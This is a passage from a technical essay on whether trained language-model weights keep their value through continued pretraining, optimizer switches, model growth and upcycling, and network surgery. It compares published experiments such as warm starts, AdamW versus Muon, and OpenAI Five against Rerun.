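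The rule also suggests that existing weights quickly lose their value as a starting point. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, then for a developer with an unchanged budget, continued training beats a fresh run only if q is above 0.83 after one year and above 0.97 after two. A small update easily beats a fresh run that uses the same small amount of compute, but a series of such updates can be worse than saving the compute for one larger run. If a developer spends a tenth of the original compute on an update every month for a year, the model ends up at an effective compute of about 4.6, even with q = 1. Saving that compute for one fresh run at the end of the year would give 7.2, but the monthly updates give the developer an improved model to use all year. Some growth models assume continuous retraining, which is the limiting case of these frequent small updates.

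Adding the two terms treats q as a constant, although q may be lower the longer the old run lasted. It also leaves out forgetting and the compute used for replay. Finally, it holds the network's size fixed, whereas a developer with ten times the effective compute would normally train a bigger network. To do that with continued training, the developer would first have to enlarge the old network.

The results on English text suggest a q of about 1 for ordinary new data. Continuing training on the second corpus matched a run on both, so 1 + q is 2 if the two corpora are the same size. But m was 1 in that experiment, so estimating q for a better method requires other evidence.

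### Warm starts in small image networks

The best-known evidence against warm starts comes from image recognition. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) split a set of labelled pictures into two random halves. They trained a network on one half until it stopped improving, then on all the pictures. They also trained a second network from random weights on all the pictures. The table gives the percentage of new pictures that an 18-layer network classified correctly after training with Adam.

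| Picture set | Random start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 78.0 | 74.4 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 41.4 | 35.0 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 93.6 | 93.5 |

In the main demonstration, both networks learned the training pictures perfectly, so the gap appeared only on pictures they had not seen. The warm-started network had more training in total and the data was split at random, so neither too little training nor a difference between the halves explains the gap. Logistic regression, a simpler model, showed hardly any gap. Its error has a single lowest point that training can reach from any starting position, whereas training a deep network can end at many different points, some of which work less well on new pictures.

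Ash and Adams then tried many combinations of learning rate and batch size, the number of examples per step. Some warm-started networks matched those trained from random weights, but they took about as long to train. Their final weights bore little resemblance to their starting weights, which suggests that they did well by forgetting the first round. Under the break-even rule, the old run no longer had a value of 1. Stopping the first round early didn't help much either, since a few passes through the first half of the data were enough to do damage.

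The remedy that worked was simple. Before each new round, the researchers shrank every weight towards zero and added a little random noise:

new starting weight = λ × old weight + noise, with λ between 0 and 1

The "shrink and perturb" method multiplies the existing weights by a factor λ and adds random noise before training continues. With λ = 1 and no noise, it is an ordinary warm start, and with λ near 0 it is close to a random one. Shrinking all the weights together largely preserves which answer the network prefers while making it less confident. A warm-started network gets much larger gradients from new pictures than from familiar ones, and lowering its confidence brings the two closer together. The method closed the accuracy gap and still trained faster than a random start. Stronger shrinking tended to raise accuracy but also lengthened the training, so a developer has to balance the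 two when choosing λ.

Researchers now regard this gap as one form of loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn new things as training goes on. Oh, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling*, point to growing weights as one of the main causes. Weights tend to get larger throughout training, and a network with very large weights can respond erratically to small changes in its input. Their method rescales each layer after every step:

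scaling factor = (λ × initial size + (1 − λ) × current size) / current size

If a layer has doubled in size and λ is 0.1, the factor is 0.95, so the layer shrinks by 5%. The method also adjusts the network's other parameters so that rescaling doesn't change its outputs. Oh and colleagues repeated the experiment with half the pictures and then all of them. In most of the smaller networks, an ordinary penalty on large weights was enough to beat a fresh start, but it gave no advantage in a larger one, where shrink and perturb worked well. Their own method roughly matched or beat the best alternative at every size they tried.

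These gaps are not a reliable guide to the size of any gap in language models. The image networks trained on the same few tens of thousands of pictures hundreds of times, while a language model sees most of its pretraining text once or a few times. Ash and Adams also kept the learning rate constant in most of their tests, whereas continued pretraining depends on raising it again and then lowering it. Language models usually have layers that normalise the size of internal signals, and their training usually shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Researchers have proposed both as protection against loss of plasticity. The 10-billion-weight model that matched its retrained counterpart shows that a warm start does not always make a language model worse.

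### Language models after long pretraining

Language models do seem to lose some of their ability to learn, but more gradually. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, measured the effect in more than 450 runs with networks of 15 million to 1 billion weights. They pretrained base models on D₁ tokens of web text and then continued on D₂ tokens of computer code or mathematics. This formula fitted the final loss best:

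loss = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−(α₂ − α₃ ln D₁)) + E

A, E and the three α's are positive constants, and E is the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove. Because of the α₁ term, a longer-trained base starts from a lower loss. The exponent on D₂ sets how fast further training lowers the loss. It gets smaller as D₁ grows, so a longer-trained base also gains less from each additional token.

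The exponent declines slowly, with the logarithm of D₁. Liew and Kato give 10^17 tokens as an example of the theoretical limit, where the exponent would reach zero. If that were the limit, a base trained on 10 trillion tokens would have an exponent roughly 43% smaller than one trained on 10 billion. This extrapolates far beyond their experiments, and they expect the formula to break down well before the limit.

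This is a direct problem for a fixed q. In every setting Liew and Kato tried, formulas in which the two stages contributed independently fitted worse, and a plain sum of two terms fitted worst. For mathematics text, the sum's typical error was 0.0074, compared with 0.0017 for the formula above. The effect remained with replay, and also when training started from a copy of the weights saved before the learning rate fell. However, the optimizer stayed the same, so the formula describes how old weights learn from new text, not how they respond to a better method.

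The good result at 10 billion weights is consistent with this. That model had been trained on a few dozen tokens per weight before its second stage, whereas Liew and Kato trained theirs on about 200 or more. Developers of small commercial models use far more tokens per weight, because a small model trained on a lot of text costs little to run. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per weight.

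Longer pretraining can also make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took copies of the open model OLMo-1B from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each one to follow instructions. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, though, the copy from 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% worse at following instructions than the copy from 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. It performed about as well as a copy with half as much pretraining.

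To find out why, Springer and colleagues trained much smaller models and added random noise of a fixed strength to their weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged it. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage to models that had trained longer. More pretraining improves the base model but makes it more fragile, and beyond some point the damage from a given change to the weights outweighs the gain from the extra pretraining. A lower learning rate postpones that point but limits how much the model can learn from the new data. Liew and Kato also found that long-trained models had larger gradients in their second stage of training, which suggests that their loss responds more sharply to changes in the weights.

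The damage did not appear in the 7-billion-weight OLMo model, even after 3 trillion tokens. Larger models may be more resistant, or this one may not have trained for long enough. The smaller model showed damage at about 2,500 tokens per weight, and the larger one had trained on only about 430. If this ratio determines when the damage appears, the larger model would reach that point at around 17 trillion tokens.

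This fragility is probably a bigger obstacle to a new pretraining method than to light fine-tuning. Benefiting much from a better method requires changing the weights a lot, which takes a high learning rate. The experiments did not include continued pretraining with a new method, so the severity of the effect there is unknown.

### Changing the optimizer

The switch from Adam to Muon comes closest to the case of the overnight optimizer. Most of the tests use AdamW, the common version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Muon's advantage in pretraining is well supported. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that it consistently matched or beat AdamW on networks of 30 billion and 72 billion weights, trained on 3 trillion and 1 trillion tokens respectively. It is less clear whether a model pretrained with AdamW also benefits from switching to Muon.

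Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, tested this in 2025. It pretrained two versions of a 16-billion-weight model on 1.2 trillion tokens, one with each optimizer, then fine-tuned each version separately with each optimizer.

*The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues, October 2026) reports a more thorough experiment of the same kind on a network with 1.2 billion weights. The team pretrained the network separately on 24 billion and 193 billion tokens, and repeated each fine-tuning run three times. The table gives average scores across four benchmarks for Moonshot AI's experiment and six for Zhao and colleagues'. Scores are comparable only within a row.

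| Test | AdamW, then AdamW | AdamW, then Muon | Muon, then AdamW | Muon, then Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 24 billion tokens | 15.8 | 17.2 | 17.0 | 18.8 |
| Zhao and colleagues, 193 billion tokens | 22.0 | 21.9 | 24.7 | 27.6 |
| Moonshot AI, 1.2 trillion tokens | 56.2 | 56.7 | 55.7 | 59.2 |

Using Muon for both pretraining and fine-tuning gave the best result every time. A crude estimate of q is the gain that an AdamW-trained model gets from fine-tuning with Muon, divided by the gain that a Muon-trained model gets. With 24 billion tokens of pretraining, the AdamW-trained model gained 1.4 points and the Muon-trained model gained 1.8, which puts q at nearly 80%. With 193 billion tokens, the AdamW-trained model gained nothing, while the Muon-trained model gained 2.9 points. Moonshot AI's figures put q at about 12%.

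These ratios are uncertain, because the differences are small and the scores vary by up to about half a point from run to run. Moonshot AI published no such margins. But the drop between the first two rows is large, as one would expect if long pretraining makes a network less able to learn in a new way. When fm is 3, the break-even rule requires a q of 0.67, which the lightly trained model would meet and the other two would fall far short of.

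Zhao and colleagues interpret their results more positively, concluding that changing optimizers carries little or no penalty. Both readings fit the data. A developer choosing an optimizer for fine-tuning wants to know whether Muon will harm a model trained with AdamW, and on this evidence it usually won't. But someone hoping to bring an old model up to the standard of a new one needs Muon to improve the model.

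Other researchers had found that it could do harm. In tests by Qu and colleagues, Llama 2-7B did worse on mathematics problems after fine-tuning with Muon. On mathematics and code, Muon also turned the weights 5.6 to 7.4 times as far from their original direction as Adam did. The model also forgot more with Muon. Its average score on common-sense questions fell from 63.5 to 55.4, compared with 56.8 with Adam. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) similarly found in *Optimizer-Model Consistency* that models forget less when fine-tuned with the same optimizer used in pretraining, and learn the new task at least as well.

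Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2-7B, but Muon beat AdamW in their tests, by 41.2 to 38.2 on average and by about two points on the same kind of mathematics problem. The results probably disagree because the training material differed. Qu and colleagues used 100,000 mathematics examples, while Zhao and colleagues used a broad mixture of tasks, which gives a model less opportunity to forget everything but one subject. Their smaller model still forgot more when the optimizers differed, but this didn't lower its benchmark scores. The choice of optimizer made little difference for Alibaba's Qwen models, which have had much more pretraining than Llama 2. The same was true in reinforcement learning, where one Qwen model went from 51.2% to 77.8% on a set of mathematics problems with AdamW and to 78.2% with Muon.

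Fine-tuning only approximates what the break-even rule describes. Zhao and colleagues also tested a closer match by continuing pretraining on the original kind of text. Using AdamW in both stages gave a loss of 2.6592, and using Muon in both gave 2.6099. Switching from AdamW to Muon for the second stage gave 2.6580, which closed about 2% of the gap.

That doesn't mean q was 0.02, because the second stage used learning rates of only a fortieth to a twentieth of the earlier peak and so could change the weights only a little. Even the Muon-trained model gained just 0.0015 from using Muon instead of AdamW in that stage, and the AdamW-trained model gained 0.0012, four fifths as much. The old weights benefited from the better optimizer almost as much as weights trained with Muon from the beginning, but they couldn't recover what the first stage had missed. This agrees with the rule, under which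 the old run counts as 1 however good the new method is. But the model had trained on only 24 billion tokens, and the fine-tuning results suggest that the share would be lower after a longer first stage.

The team first used the same learning rate for every combination, and matching optimizers appeared to help. The advantage disappeared once they tuned the rate separately for each combination. Some earlier reports of a mismatch may therefore reflect badly chosen settings, although Qu and colleagues had also searched for the best rate in each case.

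Zhao and colleagues also trained networks from scratch with a random mixture of the two optimizers. Using Muon for a random 10% of steps throughout pretraining gave about 74% of the improvement in loss that came from using it for every step. A small amount of the better method can evidently help a lot if it is used from early on. A developer who discovers a better optimizer shortly after a run has begun can switch at once and probably keep most of the benefit, while the owner of a finished model would need a substantial further run to get much of it.

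Muon may be an extreme case of this. Shen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer*, argue that it makes its fastest progress early in training and then tends to overshoot as the network nears a good solution. In their experiments, starting with Muon and switching to AdamW later kept the fast start and improved the final result. If so, Muon would help least at the stage where an existing model would adopt it. However, the language-model test behind their main comparison was tiny and used a collection of Shakespeare's writing, and larger runs don't clearly show Muon's lead fading. In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, its advantage in loss grew from 0.048 with 24 billion tokens to 0.064 with 193 billion.

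A different optimizer might help most near the end of training, in which case an old model could get nearly all of the benefit from a short continuation. Better data can already work this way. Developers often save their best texts for the last part of pretraining, when the learning rate is falling. One team that Ibrahim and colleagues mention improved its model by finishing with 50 billion tokens from a high-quality mixture that was 60% replay. An efficiency multiplier doesn't show when in a run the saving arises, so two methods with the same multiplier could differ greatly in value to the owner of a finished model.

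## Growing a trained model into a larger one

Continued training keeps a network at its original size, which limits what a developer with much more compute can get from old weights. Model growth removes that limit by building a larger network from the weights of a smaller trained one and then training it further. Much of the research concerns how to choose starting values for the weights that the smaller network didn't have.

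### Adding units and layers without changing the output

Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015), in *Net2Net*, showed how to enlarge a network so that it computes exactly the same function as before. Suppose a hidden unit, one of the elements that make up a layer, has output h and feeds the next layer through a weight of 0.8. To widen the layer, the developer adds a second unit with the same incoming weights. It receives the same inputs, so its output is also h. With both outgoing weights at 0.8, the contribution to the next layer would double to 1.6h. The developer therefore gives each copy a weight of 0.4:

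0.4h + 0.4h = 0.8h

The next layer receives the same total as before, so the network's output doesn't change. With k copies of the unit, each would get an outgoing weight of 0.8/k.

Two copied units with identical incoming and outgoing weights also have identical gradients, so ordinary training would keep them identical, and the wider layer would do no more than the narrow one. Chen and colleagues therefore add a little random noise to the copied weights. The new network then matches the old one only approximately, but its copies can learn different things.

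To make a network deeper, the developer can insert a layer that initially returns its input. Transformers make this easy, because each part of a layer adds its result to what it received:

output = x + f(x)

A new residual layer adds f(x) to its input x. If the last weight matrix in f is all zeros, f(x) = 0 and x passes through unchanged. The layer can still learn, because the gradient for those weights depends on the signals that reach them, not on their current values. LLaMA Pro, an enlarged version of Meta's Llama, used this method.

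The new layer's other weights are usually copied from one neighbouring layer or averaged from two. Cao, Wang and Aletras (2025), in *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling*, point out that averaging can mix unrelated functions. The units in a layer have no natural order, so the 57th unit of one layer may do a different job from the 57th unit of the next. Their method pairs units with similar weights before averaging them. They used it to extend Llama 3.1 8B from 32 layers to 48, and after training on another 1.5 billion tokens, the larger model did better overall than models extended with earlier methods.

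In the original *Net2Net* image-recognition experiments, a network grown from a narrower one reached the same final accuracy as a network trained from random weights, but sooner. The network's final size determined how accurate it could become.

### Stacking copied layers

A cruder method is to copy all the trained layers and put the copies on top of the originals, so that a 12-layer model becomes a 24-layer one that runs through the same layers twice. This changes the output, usually for the worse, because the copy of the first layer now receives the output of the twelfth. The copies don't need added noise to diverge from the originals, because they sit at different depths and so get different inputs and gradients. In the models that *From Growing to Looping* (2026) describes, the copied layers start with the same optimizer running averages as the originals and diverge only through training.

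Stacking saves compute because the network is shallower early in the run and so needs less compute per token. Gong and colleagues introduced progressive stacking in 2019 to train BERT, an early language model, by doubling its layers at intervals. Later work tried to improve on plain copying. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (Mallik, Janowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned growth method from 2023 that uses a few training steps to find a good rule for combining the small network's weights into the large one's.

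Some of the reported savings depended on a weak baseline. A model usually performs best only after its learning rate has finished its scheduled decline. If an ordinary run has a 24-hour schedule and a grown model finishes in 16 hours, comparing the two at hour 16 measures the ordinary model while its learning rate is still high. *No Train No Gain* (Kaddour, Key and colleagues, 2023) gave every method the same time budget and let the learning rate fall completely within it. The table shows the resulting scores for T5, a small language model, on a test of following instructions.

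| Training time | Ordinary training | Layer stacking |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 34.2 | 38.9 |
| 12 hours | 38.3 | 39.2 |
| 24 hours | 39.5 | 38.9 |

Stacking helped a lot in the shortest run and slightly hurt in the longest, although training loss was still slightly lower with stacking after 24 hours. These runs used a single chip, so they provide little direct evidence about frontier models, but the benefit faded in the same way in later, larger experiments.

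*Stacking Your Transformers* (2024) gave stronger evidence for the method. It compared several ways of growing a language model and found that stacking whole copies of the layers was the most efficient. A stacked model with 7 billion weights needed 194 billion tokens to reach the loss that a model of the same size trained from scratch reached after 300 billion.

A developer can also use the compute saved by growing a model to make the final model better. *UpLoop* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a quarter of the final depth, grows the model twice, and uses the saved compute to run its middle layers repeatedly in the last stage. At 1.3 billion weights, the resulting model had a loss of 2.40, compared with 2.43 for an ordinary model trained with the same total compute. Some of that gain comes from the repeated layers, but growth seems to have helped too, because a smaller model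 that repeated its layers from the start used 1.2 times as much compute as the grown version and had a slightly higher loss.

Stacking works even though it disturbs the model's output, which suggests that preserving the output exactly isn't essential. Mallik and colleagues tested this by widening models in a way that deliberately didn't preserve the old function. They multiplied the old weights by 0.4, filled the new positions with zeros and added noise everywhere, much as Ash and Adams did with image networks. The enlarged model recovered the small model's loss within a few steps. In tests on models with up to 610 million weights, it then consistently did better than a model enlarged by the *Net2Net* method.

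### Turning a dense model into a mixture of experts

An ordinary (dense) transformer uses all of its layers' weights on every token. A mixture of experts replaces the feed-forward part of a layer, which holds most of the layer's weights, with several alternatives called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. The model can therefore hold many more weights without doing much more arithmetic per token.

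Upcycling turns a dense model into a mixture of experts. The developer copies the feed-forward part once for each expert, keeps the other weights, and adds a router with random weights. The router gives its chosen experts shares that add up to 1. If it picks two experts with shares g₁ and g₂, and both compute the same function f, then

g₁f(x) + g₂f(x) = f(x)

At first, the new model produces the same output as the dense model whichever experts the router picks, because the experts are identical copies. The copies then diverge, sometimes slowly, because the router sends them different tokens. *Marco-MoE* (2026), a report on a family of multilingual models, warns that plain copying makes the experts less likely to specialise. One remedy, drop-upcycling, resets a fraction of each copy's weights to random values.

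Adding experts to a model that already has some requires much less noise in the copied weights than upcycling a dense model does. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) say in *Beyond Sunk Costs* that upcycling a dense model may take noise more than half as large as the normal spread of the weights, because its router is still untrained. With a trained router, noise of about 1% of that spread was enough. It raised benchmark accuracy by about 1% compared with exact copies, and larger amounts could do harm.

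Upcycling is harder when the new model has many small experts, as many recent models do. A developer can cut the dense feed-forward part into slices whose outputs add up to the original output, but the router then has to choose a complete set of slices. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a paper on Nvidia's training software, solves this by cutting the part in two, copying both halves, and giving the copies matching router weights. A router that picks the top two experts then always gets one copy of each half. *DivMoE* (2026) reports that accuracy can fall to almost random when small experts come from a single dense model. Nvidia's approach restored accuracy to 51.1%, but the experts began with very similar router scores. *DivMoE* instead takes experts from several dense models, each trained further on a subject such as mathematics or code.

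Reported savings from upcycling often combine the savings from reusing old weights with those from switching to a mixture of experts. *Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, 2026) reports that Alibaba upcycled a dense model with 1.8 billion weights into Qwen1.5-MoE, which performed about as well as a dense 7-billion-weight model and cost roughly a quarter as much to train. But a mixture of experts is usually cheaper to train than a dense model of similar quality even without upcycling, so the comparison doesn't show how much Alibaba saved by reusing old weights.

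### Large models grown from smaller ones

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, used stacking to train a large commercial model. Its *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 560 billion weights, of which about 27 billion are active for each token. The team first trained a 14-layer version on tens of billions of tokens, stacked two copies to make 28 layers, and trained the larger model on about 20 trillion tokens. Training continued from the same point in the data and the learning-rate schedule, so the growth step happened within a single run.

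In Meituan's experiments, the loss of a grown model first rose, then fell faster than that of a model with random initial weights and ended lower. The published curve comes from a smaller test model with 6 billion active weights, and the company gives no figure for the compute saved. Growth seems to have helped mainly by providing a better starting point. The compute used to train the small model can't account for most of the saving, since even 100 billion tokens at half the depth would be only about 0.25% of the compute in the main run. Meituan suggests that small models quickly find good weights and that stacking may help prevent the weights from settling into a poor arrangement. It also found signs that training the small model for too long made the large one learn less from each token.

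Wang and colleagues had the opposite aim of making use of a model that had already trained for a long time. They trained a mixture of experts with 17 billion weights on 600 billion tokens, doubled its layers from 28 to 56, and trained it on another 300 billion. They then doubled its experts from 96 to 192 and trained the resulting 70-billion-weight model on 100 billion more. Average accuracy on a set of benchmarks rose from 58.6% to 62.0% and then to 64.2%.

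A model trained from random weights with the same amount of new compute scored 58.0%, so the grown model scored 10.6% higher in relative terms. This is the right comparison for someone who already has the 17-billion-weight model. It leaves out the compute used on the first 600 billion tokens, so it doesn't show that growth takes less total compute to produce a 70-billion-weight model.

The team examined that question by growing a model from 3 billion weights to 6 billion at different points in its training. With a fixed amount of new compute, the larger model turned out better when the original had trained for longer before it was grown.

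| Steps before growth | Accuracy just after growth | Accuracy after further training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random weights) | 30.6 | 38.8 |
| 8,000 | 35.7 | 42.1 |
| 48,000 | 42.3 | 47.2 |
| 96,000 | 46.2 | 48.5 |

The least trained model gained 6.4 points after growth and the most trained gained only 2.3, which fits Liew and Kato's finding that long-trained weights learn more slowly. When the researchers also counted the compute spent before growth, growing a model worked about as well as training the 6-billion-weight model from scratch, or slightly better. It did worse only when growth came so late that little of the budget remained. The researchers advise spending at least about as much compute after growth as before it.

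*InfiX-V1* (2026) gives a more favourable result on total compute. The model, released in November 2026, has 209 billion weights, 14 billion of them active, and grew in four steps during pretraining. In preliminary experiments on a series of test models, the developers compared a single increase in depth with training at full size throughout. They fitted the loss to total compute C, including the compute spent before growth:

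- training from scratch: loss = 2.426 × C^(−0.0597)
- growing: loss = 2.394 × C^(−0.0597)

To reach the same loss, the grown model needs (2.394/2.426)^(1/0.0597) ≈ 0.80 times the compute, a saving of about 20%. The developers gave both curves the same exponent, which makes the saving 20% at every scale, so the equations can't show whether it would shrink in longer runs. The developers also report that the finished model delivers about eight times as much "intelligence per compute" as its closest competitor, but that figure reflects the data and the rest of the training recipe as well as growth.

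Shravan's LightningLM grew from a dense model with 1.78 billion weights, through mixture-of-experts models with 5 billion and 9 billion, to one with about 119 billion weights and 460 experts per layer. Each stage used only one machine with eight chips. To fit the last stage into memory, Shravan stored the experts in compressed form and trained small corrections to them, called adapters, with 2.26 billion weights in total. More than 100 billion weights in the experts stayed unchanged, so the last stage trained only a small part of the model.

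LightningLM reached a training loss of 1.78. The evidence that it succeeded is that its loss on held-out text fell from stage to stage, with no benchmark scores. It shows that such a run is possible, but it is a poor guide to how much growing a model saves.

| Model | Growth | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash, 560 billion weights | 14 to 28 layers | Random start, in a smaller test model | Lower final loss |
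| Wang and colleagues, 70 billion | Twice the layers, then twice the experts | Random start with the same new compute | 10.6% higher accuracy |
| *InfiX-V1*, 209 billion | Four steps in depth and width | Random start with the same total compute, in test models | Same loss with about 20% less compute |
| LightningLM, 119 billion | Dense model to ever larger mixtures | Its own earlier stages | Falling loss |

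The developers disagree about where copied layers should go. Wang and colleagues got better results by placing each copy directly after its original. In a well-trained model, the average size of the weights tends to rise from the early layers to the late ones. Stacking the copies on top of the originals causes a sudden drop where the copies begin, about ten times the usual difference between neighbouring layers, and part of the later training goes to repairing it. *InfiX-V1* found no clear advantage in placing copies next to their originals, and doing so would also have broken the model's alternating pattern of two kinds of attention layer.

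How long the small model has trained may explain part of the difference. Wang and colleagues saw the advantage only after the small model had trained on about 20 tokens per active weight. LongCat-Flash's 14-layer version probably had around 13 billion active weights, so it would have reached that threshold at about 270 billion tokens. Meituan stacked its layers well before then.

### When old weights stop helping

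Upcycling has the best-documented limits. In *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Liew, Kato and Takase (2025) trained dense models with up to 1 billion weights, upcycled them, and continued training for different lengths of time. The loss followed the same kind of formula that Liew and Kato later found for continued pretraining, in which a longer first run lowers the starting loss but slows later progress. The researchers attribute this to the copied experts already being close to a good solution, which makes it hard for them to diverge and specialise.

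A mixture of experts trained from random weights starts far behind but improves faster, and it eventually catches up. To estimate when, Liew and colleagues consider a dense model trained on D* tokens, upcycled to eight experts, and trained on D* more. They then find the D* at which a mixture trained from scratch on just D* tokens does equally well. If the dense model has N weights, the answer is roughly

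D* ≈ 4 × (N / 10⁹)^(−0.7 + 0.04 ln(N / 10⁹)) billion tokens

This gives 4 billion tokens for a dense model with 1 billion weights, and just over 1 billion tokens for one with 7 billion weights, which is beyond the range of the experiments. Commercial training runs use thousands of times as many tokens.

The threshold counts less against upcycling than it seems to, because it applies only when the old and new runs are equally long. If the 1-billion-weight model had already trained on 100 billion tokens, the same fitted equations would put the crossover at about 50 billion new tokens. The two curves are so close together there that a small error in the fit would move the crossover a long way. Upcycling helps when the new run is short and may hold the model back when the run is long, and this general pattern is more reliable than any particular threshold.

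This pattern may also explain why earlier studies disagreed about how much training a model built from scratch needs to match an upcycled one. The inventors of upcycling found that it needed about 120% of the dense model's original training, while a later team found that it needed less than 100%. Liew and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in model size and the amount of earlier training. They also find that a developer without an existing model should train the final one directly, because training a dense model just to upcycle it wastes compute.

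That last result seems to conflict with the 20% saving in *InfiX-V1*, but the two cases differ. The *InfiX-V1* tests added layers to a model that was already a mixture of experts, so its experts had specialised and its router worked. Copied layers also have different positions in the network, whereas upcycled experts start as interchangeable copies in the same place.

The amount of growth matters too. Mallik and colleagues trained dense models with up to 1.2 billion weights and found that doubling a model's size was the most reliable choice. When they grew a model beyond some limit, one trained from scratch improved just as fast. The benefit of growth was largest in runs of under 20 tokens per weight and shrank in longer ones. LongCat-Flash trained on roughly 740 tokens per active weight, far outside that range. Meituan evidently thought growth was still worthwhile, but its published curve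 doesn't establish how much of the advantage remained after 20 trillion tokens.

### What a grown model inherits

A grown model inherits many of the small model's design choices, and the tokenizer is one of the hardest to change. A standard language model has separate weights for each token in its vocabulary, and its later layers have learned to work with text split that way. All four LightningLM models have the same vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, the same width and the same repeating pattern of layers. Shravan describes growth as preserving the connections that a model's parts have learned to use with one another. In several cases, the growth step damaged something the model relied on, but the enlarged model still looked normal, with a plausible loss.

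The shape of a model's layers also limits how it can grow. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Nexusformer* that the attention part of a standard transformer is hard to widen, because its weight matrices have fixed dimensions and enlarging them disrupts what they have learned. They replace these matrices with a structure that a developer can extend with blocks of zeros. Growing such a model from 240 million weights to as many as 440 million took up to 41.5% less compute than growing a rival expandable design to the same quality. But a developer has to build in this structure from the start, so the method can't be used to grow an existing standard transformer. Developers can sometimes alter inherited parts directly, as OpenAI did with its game-playing system OpenAI Five, but this is different from growing a model.

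The old weights also need to keep changing. In *Growing Transformers*, Bochkov (2025) built a nine-layer model three layers at a time and froze each group before adding the next. This cut the weights being trained at the final stage from 180.5 million to 105 million, which saves memory. However, the final perplexity was 4.12, compared with 3.71 when all the layers trained together. Freezing prevented the early layers from adapting to the ones above them.

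As in the tests of continued pretraining by Ibrahim and colleagues, the grown and fresh models mostly used the same training method (m = 1 in the break-even rule). The results therefore measure only how much of the old compute's value is kept after enlargement, and they don't show that growth can transfer a new training method to an old model. Wang and colleagues' result at equal total compute suggests that the old run can keep nearly all its value if a long enough run follows.

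A developer who discovers a better optimizer could also use it to train a new small model and then grow that model into a larger one. The larger model would get the full benefit of the discovery, but it would reuse nothing from the old model.

Growth can itself be an algorithmic advance of this kind. Doing the early part of a run on a smaller network can reduce compute by 20%, which is an efficiency multiplier of 1.25. If a model was trained at full size from the start, its owner can't recover that compute, but they could still enlarge the model further or use the method for its successor.

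## Replacing parts of a trained network

Growing a network adds more of the same parts, but developers may also want to replace a part with a better one or give the network inputs it has never received. OpenAI made many such changes to OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. It then used the finished code to train a second system from random weights. The two systems still provide the clearest direct comparison between altering a trained network and starting again.

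### Surgery on OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base in matches of about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five controlled all five players on a team with copies of one recurrent network, which carries a memory from each moment of the game to the next. It learned by reinforcement learning, mostly from games against itself, starting on 30 June 2018. On 13 April 2019 it beat the world champions, Team OG, 2–0, and a few days later it won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public.

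During those ten months, the game's publisher released new versions with different rules and items, while OpenAI's researchers gave the network more information, allowed it more actions and revised its layout. Something important changed about every two weeks, too often to retrain from scratch each time. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the researchers' alternative, which they named surgery. They edited the old weights so that the new network would act exactly as the old one did, and then continued training.

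Suppose a layer computes y = Wx from its inputs x, and the researchers want to add new inputs x′, such as the time until a certain monster appears. They give the new inputs weights of zero:

y = Wx + 0 × x′ = Wx

If the weights for new information start at zero, the network at first behaves as before, and training can change them if the information helps. New units inside a layer had random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, which preserved the output, as the *Net2Net* method also does.

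An exact match was sometimes impossible. In August 2018 the researchers doubled the network's memory from 2,048 units to 4,096, increasing its weights from 44 million to 157 million. The memory feeds back into itself, so large random values for the new weights would have disrupted what the network had learned, while zeros would have left the new units permanently identical to one another. The researchers used small random values, but made them as large as they could without noticeably reducing the system's skill.

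The researchers also had to introduce new actions slowly. When they first let the network control "buyback", which returns a dead hero to the game for a price, it used the action badly, and its whole strategy began to adapt to games in which everyone misused buyback. They therefore phased in such changes, gradually raising the share of training games that included them from 0% to 100%. After each surgery, they kept the learning rate at zero for several hours while the optimizer's running averages adjusted to the new network.

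More than twenty surgeries succeeded, and many others failed. By the match with Team OG, training had used about 770 petaflop/s-days of compute (one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10^15 operations per second). The researchers had switched to a new version of the game only eight days before the match, which would have been impossible if they had needed to train a new network.

### The Rerun experiment

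From 18 May to 12 July 2019, the team trained a new network from random weights in a run they called Rerun. Rerun used the final game version, network layout and code throughout, with no surgery.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 months, including 180 days of training | 2 months |
| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | 770 ± 50 by the championship match | 150 ± 5 |
| Surgeries | Over 20 | None |
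| Result | Beat the world champions | Won over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five |

Rerun used about a fifth of the compute and produced a much stronger player. The team stopped it then because they only wanted to check that the final code could reproduce the original result. They thought it would have kept improving, since its skill was still rising and they had not yet lowered the learning rate to its planned final value.

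The compute figures cover only the chips that updated the weights, about 30% of the cost of training. Berner and colleagues also warn that the total for OpenAI Five is uncertain, because surgery makes it hard to say which earlier work belongs to the final run. These problems are too small to account for a fivefold difference, but the experiment compares only one run of each kind.

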